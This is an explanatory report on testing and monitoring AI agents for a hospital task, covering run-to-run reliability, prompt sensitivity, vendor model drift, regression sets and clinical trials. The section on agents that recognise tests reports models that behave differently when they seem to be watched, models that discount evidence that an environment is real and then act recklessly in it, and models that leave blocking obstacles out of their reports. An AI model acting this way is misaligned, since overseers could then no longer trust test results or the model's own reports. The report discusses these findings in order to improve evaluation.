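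Repeated runs tended to contain the same kinds of action in a different order. The changing order makes an agent harder to audit, even when its final answer is right. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Most agents still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the request hurt performance more, especially on GAIA. The researchers attribute this difference to τ-bench's narrow range of actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may run an entirely different web search. If they are right, a hospital should worry more about wording when it gives an agent many tools to choose from.

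The agents' confidence became better calibrated, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every list and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a nurse choose which lists to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance, though two recent Claude models did modestly better. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the full τ-bench came from its faulty answer key, which marked correct work as wrong. Calibration improved when the team dropped the faulty tasks.

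Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

The trend is less certain than these separate findings. Each τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points, and the team tested only one set of surrounding software on each benchmark. Accuracy and overall reliability are measured on different scales, so it is hard to say what "slower" means. The metrics for tool failures and format changes make up two ninths of the overall score, and most models had little room to improve on either because they were already near the maximum.

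Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons why they could be wrong. First, a straight line through their initial results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Second, they concede that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, but for high-stakes work without supervision they would want 99.9% to 99.999%.

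Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did not use this definition, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent, what demands it will face, or what its operating conditions are. That seems right for agents in general, but hospital B can define all three for its own use and report an ordinary failure rate, such as one wrong list per twelve records.

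### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Benthall and Clark illustrate this with an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing four steps without a mistake is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. They offer this calculation as an "intuition pump", not a measurement. In a company magazine article, *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured*, TinyFish gives a longer example, in which an agent with 99% success per step has only about an even chance of completing 70 steps without a mistake. TinyFish objects that the calculation needs one success rate that applies to every step, and that the evidence doesn't provide one.

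The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose each of the four steps goes wrong in 10% of runs. If the errors always fall in the same runs, perhaps because those records are hard, 90% of runs have no error. If no run has more than one error, only 60% have none. Independence gives 66%, which lies between these extremes, and nobody can tell where a real agent would fall without looking at whole runs.

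Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent with a 90% success rate per step repairs half of its errors before they do damage, its effective rate rises to 95%, and it completes 81% of four-step tasks. But an early error can lead to further harm. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record at the start, the run has already failed, and each later step may add another wrong booking.

For these reasons, hospital B should measure success over complete runs. Success rates for single steps are still useful for finding where the runs go wrong.

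### How long a task a model can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures success on whole tasks of different lengths. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains the method in three steps:

1. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task.
2. They estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time.
3. They find the length at which the chance equals a chosen level, usually 50%. This length is the model's time horizon.

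*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for November 2026. Horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

A horizon of 27 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The model itself may work for much less time. The horizon also does not measure consistency, since the model might always complete the same half of the tasks or have an even chance on each. Horizons can therefore grow quickly while consistency hardly improves, so METR's results do not contradict those of Rabanser and colleagues.

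Few hospitals would accept an agent that fails half the time, so the horizon at 80% success is more relevant to them. As of February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. If the model's risk of failure had been the same for each hour's worth of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 4 hours 40 minutes. The shorter estimate suggests that it failed a fair number of short tasks for reasons other than their length. A long horizon therefore does not guarantee success on a short job such as reading one patient's record.

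The 27-hour figure also covers only work that a program or an answer key can check. METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Most of Hospital B's task can be checked this way, but deciding whether "consider repeating the scan" is a recommendation takes some judgement.

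### Changing the instructions

Rabanser and colleagues reworded users' requests, whereas Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, kept the requests fixed and changed the instructions around them. The experiment tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks: extracting data in a machine-readable format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about length and format. Each task had 30 cases, and a case passed only if it met every check.

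The starting point was a basic prompt for each job. Commey then tried four additions that might look like harmless improvements. A short reminder to follow instructions made almost no difference. The other three had large effects, in both directions:

| Model and job | Basic prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
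| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's score on extraction from 4 to 22 but cut its score on documents from 26 to 9. With the same rules, Llama 3 did slightly better on documents. Commey wrote the guidance in the last column to respect the requirements of each job, yet both models still did worse on documents with it than with the basic prompt, which is perhaps the most surprising result.

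Some of these changes reflect format more than ability. With the basic prompt, the models often wrapped the extracted data in explanations or extra markup, which the checks rejected. The document checks looked for citation markers and expected words, so a sound answer in different words could fail.

The study is small, and Commey presents it as a demonstration that prompt changes can backfire, not as an estimate of how often they do. Commey wrote the tasks, the prompts and the checks, and ran each case once. A program generated half of the document cases from templates. Similar cases tend to pass or fail together, so the results are less certain than those from 30 independent cases would be. Even so, a fall from 26 to 9 is too large to dismiss as chance.

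Added instructions still affect current models, which are far stronger than these two. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A hospital that used the same model without those instructions could not assume that results from Codex would apply to its own use.

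### When a new prompt makes a new system

In V(s, P, m), a user's wording is part of the population P, and the standing instructions are part of the configured system s. If staff phrase the same request in twenty ways, hospital B should include all twenty in its test. Strictly speaking, editing the standing instructions creates a new system.

Hospitals will not repeat a full validation after every minor wording change. Commey recommends a fixed set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. Hospital B could rerun its 200 records with the new prompt and count how many results differ. That count means little by itself, because an agent's results can differ between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Across two runs with the same prompt, the erratic agent would change its result on 32% of records, or 64 of the 200, while the steady agent would change none.

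So the hospital should run the old prompt twice before it tries the new one. If switching to the new prompt changes no more results than repeating the old one does, and accuracy holds, the hospital could reasonably treat the two versions as one system for that use. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical methods for the related problem of measuring how consistent an agent remains under changes that preserve meaning.

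If the new prompt caused no new failures in 200 records, it could still cause them in up to about 1.5% of all records. A change that gives the agent a new tool or permission needs a new test whatever the count, because the old records may include no situation where the agent could misuse it. If the hospital keeps adjusting the prompt until the 200 records pass, it has used them for development and needs fresh records for the final test.

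### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may act differently in a test than in use because its input can include signs of the test, such as invented patient names, an inbox that never receives mail, or a request that looks like a trap. A score like EHMRG does not change when it is being studied, although clinicians may work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching.

OpenAI reports that models' awareness of evaluations has influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. According to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than the model before it. These signs are hard to interpret because researchers find many of them in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A model could recognise a test without saying so in writing, and a written remark doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. OpenAI cautions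 in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

An agent can also mistake a real environment for a simulation, which is dangerous if it takes more risks in simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes models that entered real computer systems during tests. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated, and the models discounted evidence that it was real. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless.

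A larger test does not solve this problem. Suppose hospital B's agent opens a forbidden record in 2% of runs on the wards, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test run, the hospital will find no violations in 100 runs or in 10,000. The extra runs make the estimate of V more precise only for settings that look like a test, and the hospital needs to know V on the wards.

Whether the agent recognizes that it is being tested probably matters less for hospital B's accuracy figure than for the agent's conduct, such as whether it stays within its permissions and reports that it could not open a file. An agent that cannot interpret a doctor's abbreviation will fail both in the test and in ordinary use. The hospital can make its test look more like ordinary work by using real records and real requests from staff. It can then compare the test logs with those from the first weeks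 of use to check whether the agent opens the same kinds of record and reports obstacles as often.

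## Records of vendor-hosted models: when the tested model is no longer the one in use

Hospital B's agent may get worse after launch even if the test was realistic. In the earlier example, its accuracy fell from 88% to 80% over a year. B needs to know whether the records changed (a distribution shift) or the model did, because a better prompt might help with harder records, while a changed model may require switching to a different version or vendor.

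B can separate the two if it has kept last year's records and the clinicians' lists for them. It runs this year's agent on last year's records. With s<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> for last year's system and records, and s<sub>2</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> for this year's:

V(s<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>) − V(s<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>1</sub>) = [V(s<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>1</sub>) − V(s<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>1</sub>)] + [V(s<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>) − V(s<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>1</sub>)]

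If this year's agent scores 82% on the old records, six of the eight lost points come from the agent and two from the records. B can calculate this even if the old model is no longer available, because it needs only that model's results from last year. But the six-point drop measures a change in the model only if B has kept the same prompt, tools and marking.

If a judge model does the marking, the marking can change without B noticing. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 no longer agreed with people on 6.7% of the judgements where Llama 3 had agreed with them. B should therefore save the agent's lists and have one version of the judge mark the lists from both years.

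### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known evidence that hosted models change comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of the two models behind ChatGPT, on eight kinds of task. These results changed most, or are the most informative:

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
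|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Questions answered by an agent that searched Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |

An early critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that Chen and colleagues had shown changes in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The code results support this. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail, and the first draft of the study did not check whether it was otherwise correct. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one. Format also explains some of the agent's improvement, because in March GPT-4 often gave answers that the agent's software could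 not read.

Chen and colleagues' first draft had also tested only prime numbers. The critique added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Chen and colleagues then included composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The results probably differ because the critique used only composites with no prime factor below 30, whereas many of the composites in the revised study, such as even numbers, were easy to spot.

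B can use the objection to decide what to repair, but the old test result still doesn't apply to the new version. Even by the critique's own account, a change in behaviour can break a product. If the hospital's booking software cannot read the new version's lists, patients will miss their scans however capable the model is.

Some differences between two versions' answers are due to chance. Chen and colleagues checked this on a set of opinion questions, where 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% came from the change of version.

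Both versions had dated names and were available at the same time. The study therefore shows that successive versions can differ greatly, but it does not show that the vendor altered a version after releasing it.

### Whether an outsider can tell that a model has changed

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable, although its name had not changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that anyone who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether the results were still valid.

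*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether public information would reveal a change to a vendor-hosted model. The study scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 29 questions. It also examined seven hosts that serve other developers' models. The evidence came from public documents, archived web pages, terms of service and ordinary use of each company's API, the interface through which a customer's software calls a hosted model. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence. Where no company met a criterion, they searched again for a counterexample.

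| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can request | 5 |
| States which version an undated name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider match the model in service to its published evaluation | 0 |

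Anthropic, the one company in the fifth row, met the criterion only partly. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 shows the usual problem. It refers to the tested models by general names and doesn't link them to the versions customers request, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. It listed them in its release notes, so they were not silent updates under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, which covers only undisclosed changes. Their study shows that a silent update would be hard to detect, but it cannot show how many there have been. A low score means only that they found no public evidence of a practice.

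Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later check whether the version has changed. Contracts may limit other checks, since six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing use. B should make sure its contract lets it test the model and share the results with hospital A.

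In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for actual changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a very short prompt to 189 model endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) and asked for one token in reply. Some providers also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from call to call, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests something has changed. The six providers with the most frequent changes had between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year.

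Only the providers can confirm these changes, and some, such as new hardware, may be harmless. The method costs about 14 cents a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on one large marketplace return the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text and was tested on 131 endpoints. B could use either method to decide when to retest, but neither measures whether the agent has become worse at finding missed tests.

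### An audit repeated after a year

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked whether a test for bias still describes a model a year later. Facchini had models from five providers act as investors and decide whether to fund a startup, and with how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each test of a model took 5,400 calls, 25 for each of 216 founder profiles. Facchini tested the models in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

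The study distinguishes two ways a result can go out of date. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves the same model under the same name, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model that the name referred to.

Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name a year later. It received identical prompts both times. On average, it gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. A joint test of this and eight other effects, such as those of gender and origin, showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), though no single effect passed the strictest correction for multiple tests. The preference for elite founders was almost the same in October 2026 as in September, so ordinary variation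 between runs probably doesn't explain the change over the year.

Facchini interprets this as version drift but acknowledges that the outputs cannot rule out a secret replacement. The 2025 responses also did not record which model produced them. The old audit was still of some use, because its finding that the model favoured elite founders still held and its estimate of how much was still roughly correct.

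Replacing the model made a bigger difference. The successors from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral all had significantly different patterns from the originals. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an auditor who looked only at amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen. Only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day, so other changes during the year between runs may have contributed to the differences in the other three pairs.

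The preference for elite founders did carry over from model to model. Every model showed it in every round on the original pitch, and when Facchini tried six models on six pitches, it was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. An audit of a model that is no longer available can therefore still reveal a tendency that many models share. However, this evidence comes from one task, and Facchini settled on most of the hypotheses after seeing the first two rounds of data.

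Facchini also read the providers' documents to find out how long the original models lasted:

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dated version | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 months | 3 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months | 3.5 months |
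| DeepSeek-V3.1, on the host Together AI | August 2025 | May 2026 | 9 months | Not recorded |

OpenAI and Mistral both had a policy of giving six months' notice for models of this kind, but each gave three months. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case.

### What a hospital can do about it

B should first fix the version by requesting a dated one, since the vendor can redirect an undated name to another model, and should record the model named in each response. It should also stay with one host, because hosts can apply different content filters or numerical precision to the same model. Even then, parts of the system can change. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will not change, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. In August 2025, faults in its service affected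 Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic later reported that routing errors had affected up to 16% of requests.

Next, B should plan for the version's retirement. If B needs two months to test and mark a new version and another month to run it silently, three months' notice leaves no time for a failed test. B would do better to start testing a possible successor before notice arrives.

The third step is a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that B reruns after every change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest how to organise one:

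1. Write down the behaviour that the application requires, with a threshold for each rule. Chishti and colleagues call these rules "production contracts", but they are technical requirements, not legal agreements.
2. Group the test cases by what could go wrong, and run each case several times.
3. Score each group separately, so that a good average cannot hide a serious failure.
4. Block the update if any group misses its threshold, and then adjust the prompt, switch to a fallback or test again.

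B might require the agent to find 95% of missed tests, produce a readable list every time and never open a forbidden record. The trial of this method was small, covering 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models. Results varied more between models on tasks that required a strict data format than on tasks involving databases and passwords. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, which Chishti and colleagues see as a possible sign that the model had silently changed. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since other prompts both passed and failed when repeated on the same model.

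*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the set when the model, the prompt templates or the method of ranking search results changes, and after major updates to the documents the system searches. Because vendors do not announce every change, B should also rerun it on a schedule, perhaps monthly.

Finally, B can negotiate. Facchini found no standard contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which the vendor can edit. Large customers may get better terms. B should ask for:

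- a minimum notice period for withdrawal, and a period when the old and new versions are both available;
- notice of changes to filters, default settings and routing;
- the exact model version in every response.

### Counting changed outcomes

After an update, B needs to know how many of its regression cases came out differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this:

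D = the probability that g<sub>old</sub>(x) ≠ g<sub>new</sub>(x), for a request x drawn from the system's normal work

Here g is the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. B can estimate D as the share of its regression cases whose type of outcome differs between versions. If 12 of 300 cases change, D is about 4%.

D does not measure whether the changes are good or bad. If six of the 12 changed outcomes improved and six got worse, accuracy would stay the same, but six patients would have lost a correct result. Real updates also mix gains and losses. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on medical licensing questions fell by 4.5 points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence,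 reliably predicts which cases an update will break, so someone has to check the changed cases against the clinicians' lists.

The statistic also misses changes within an outcome type. If the old version listed an overdue scan and the new one lists a blood test, both count as "found a missed test" and D stays at zero. B could define the outcome as the exact set of tests on the list, but then more outcomes would change by chance. As with a new prompt, B should compare D with the share of outcomes that change when the old version runs twice.

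Suppose B runs both versions on 300 independent cases and no outcome changes. If the true share of changed outcomes is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> = 0.0099, or about 1%

At a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year, 1% would still be 100 records. B would need about 3,000 cases without a change to lower the bound to 0.1%.

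The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. If scanned letters matter in 5% of records, about 15 of the 300 cases will be such records, and finding no changes in those 15 gives an upper bound of 18% for those records. The cases must also be independent, so ten records from each of 30 patients would provide less information than 300 records from different patients.

### Predictive models change too

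A defender of agents could reply that vendors and hospitals also retrain predictive models. Epic replaced its sepsis model, and recurring local validation assumes that hospitals will retrain theirs. The defender could also argue that using a fixed version removes most of the difference, because B can then run the same model on this year's and last year's records, as it could with EHMRG.

This is largely right while the version remains available. The 21 months of GPT-4.1 would have been long enough for a local test, a silent period and a year of use. But B has to switch models when the vendor withdraws the old one, which it may never be able to run again, whereas a hospital that retrains its own risk score chooses the date and can keep the old formula for comparison. The change may also be broader, because a new foundation model can alter how an agent searches, what it writes and when it asks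 for help, while a retrained sepsis model still returns a risk of sepsis.

Control over changes may therefore matter more than whether the system is a predictive model or an agent. Facchini draws a similar line, excluding organisations that run a model on their own computers from the argument. B could keep the same model for years if it ran one with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces) on its own computers, but it would need the equipment and staff, and its records and tools would still change. Hospitals that use Epic's model also depend on a vendor, so they are closer to B's position than users of EHMRG are.

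### When old evidence still counts

Reynolds argues that when a new version arrives, an organisation can often reuse its task definitions, rules for including cases, reference answers and scoring methods, and its evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. Claims about the model's output need new evidence if the tested system has changed materially. B can keep its records and the clinicians' lists, which were probably the most expensive part of its test, but it has to test the new version with them.

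In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A change then cancels only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, if B's records software refuses requests for forbidden files whatever the agent asks, a test of that block still holds after a model update, but a test showing that the agent doesn't try to open such files no longer counts. Srivastava has not tried the scheme in practice, and it relies on someone listing the dependencies correctly.

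Others start from a stricter default. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes an aviation standard, DO-330, under which evidence lapses after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that it is still valid. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new version, until the agent passes a new validation. That seems excessive if B has pinned the old version and it is still running, since the release does not change B's system. It makes more sense when the vendor has already replaced the model that B's agent uses.

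Where both versions are available, B can compare them directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this kind of argument, in which evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one supports keeping the system in use. B still has to check each new version against the original thresholds. If each update could lose one percentage point and still pass the comparison, five updates could take the agent from 88% to 83%.

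## Studies in real use: silent running, trials and staged autonomy

Hospital B's agent could pass every test described so far, and the hospital still wouldn't know what happens when people use it. Staff may ignore a correct list of missed tests, or the software may be too slow on a busy morning. Studies in real use can measure these problems, and sometimes whether patients are better off. The medical studies with the best measurements tested systems that only advised people, so their results are only indirect evidence about autonomous agents.

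### People using a model, compared with the model alone

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on medical advice with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

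| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out details the model needed, and they did not always take up the relevant conditions it mentioned. The models' results on medical exam questions and in conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

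The participants were not ill, and all three models date from 2024, so current models may well be better at drawing out the missing details. But a hospital that wants to know how well patients decide has to score their decisions, because the model's accuracy can be nearly three times as high.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the visit notes to GPT-4o each time the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. The clinician then sees a green tick, a yellow bell or a red warning. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

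Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda introduced the tool between January and April 2025 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. Independent physicians then checked the notes of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

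The results below cover the period after the first month. The error rates follow from two figures that Korom and colleagues give, the relative reduction and the number of visits needed to avoid one error:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
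| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The physicians judged written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. The physicians also agreed poorly on what counted as an error, scoring only 0.22 to 0.29 for agreement beyond chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

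A second trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and again randomised the clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

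The trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Agweyu and colleagues report a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Hospital B could not run a trial of that size, so it would have to rely on intermediate results, such as how many missed tests are eventually done.

### Results that depended on how staff used the tool

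In the first month, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, a result compatible with no effect. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that answers were arriving too late because many clinicians were using the model at once, a problem that testing before launch had missed. Penda rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average, adjusted the prompts, coached clinicians and told each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

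The foundation model was the same throughout, so the later improvement came from the software, the prompts and the staff. Korom and colleagues cannot separate these causes, because Penda changed them at about the same time. Another clinic that installed AI Consult without the coaching might get results like those of the first month.

Clinicians also began to make fewer mistakes before they saw the tool's feedback on a visit. The share of visits in which the tool's first answer was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI Consult group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. In the notation used earlier, this is a measured change from P to P<sub>s</sub>, the population of cases a system receives once it is in use. A test on stored notes from January would have contained more errors for the tool to catch than clinicians were making by April.

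### An assistant that answers any question about a record

ChatEHR, a system built at Stanford's hospitals, is closer to the general assistant whose population of requests nobody can define in advance. It gives a language model access to several years of a patient's record. Nigam Shah and colleagues reported in 2026 on its first year and a half. They had built seven automations, each of which applies a fixed prompt to fixed types of data for one task, such as screening patients for transfer to another hospital. Staff could also type their own questions into a chat window. The 1,075 trained users opened 23,000 sessions in the first three months.

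The hospital can evaluate an automation much as hospital B would evaluate its missed-test agent. Shah and colleagues found that benchmarks were not enough to evaluate the chat window and that they had to study how staff used it. Staff most often asked for a summary, and the team estimated that summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 other inaccuracies each. That rate may be tolerable when the clinician reading the summary knows the patient, but less so if an agent used the summary to decide what to book.

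Perhaps few hospitals can monitor use this closely. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a national survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had a language model in their records system in 2024. Among hospitals with predictive models, which are easier to check than language models, only 53.3% monitored most or all of them after launch.

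### Why silent running suits a risk score better than an agent

During Penda's first study, AI Consult also ran silently for the control group, whose clinicians could not see it, so Penda knew what warnings they would have received. Hospitals also run sepsis scores silently.

It also raised an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the hidden tool had produced several red warnings about the heart and lungs. Nobody knows whether the clinician would have acted on them. An infant in the AI Consult group also died after red warnings, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was unreliable in the early weeks. A hospital that runs a system silently should decide beforehand who will look at the hidden output and when they will step in.

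Silent running poses a further problem for agents, because an agent's later steps depend on what its earlier actions did. A risk score is complete once the software has calculated it, so hiding it from doctors doesn't weaken the test of its accuracy.

Suppose hospital B's agent finds a missed scan and tries to book it. In a silent test, the software has to block the booking but still return a response to the model. If it returns an error, the agent may try other slots or give up. If it returns a false confirmation, the agent may look up the booking, find nothing and book again. In both cases, the rest of the run would not have happened on the wards, so the hospital can score the run only up to the first blocked action.

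Many of the failures may occur after the first booking, which is the part a silent test can't cover. If the first booking is right in 95% of runs, and the agent handles what follows correctly in 90% of those, only 85.5% of runs succeed. A silent test would measure only the 95%. The version that only lists missed tests makes no bookings, so B could run it silently from start to finish.

### Three partial remedies

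B could give the agent a sandbox, which is a working copy of the booking system. The agent's changes take effect there but don't reach patients, so it can finish the run. A sandbox can reveal technical faults such as double bookings, but it leaves out patients who call to say they can't come on Tuesday and clerks who take the last slot while the agent is working. The copy also becomes less like the real system with every live booking, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

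Another remedy is to let the agent work in the live system but have a person approve each action. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, recommend this for pathology laboratories. They suggest, among other measures, making some tools read-only and holding any action that would alter the medical record until a person approves it. They have not tested such a system, but their reasoning fits B's case, because a person who rejects a wrong booking stops the error before it affects later steps.

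When a person must approve each booking, B can observe what follows a real booking, but only for bookings that the person thought were right. It never sees what the agent would have done if a rejected booking had gone through, which is what B most needs to know before it removes the approval step.

Reviewers also miss errors, especially after approving hundreds of sound proposals in a row. B can estimate how many they miss by planting some wrong proposals. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and correctly reject 30 of the agent's 1,000 real proposals. The agent then probably made about 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 errors, of which seven or eight got through. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may be harder.

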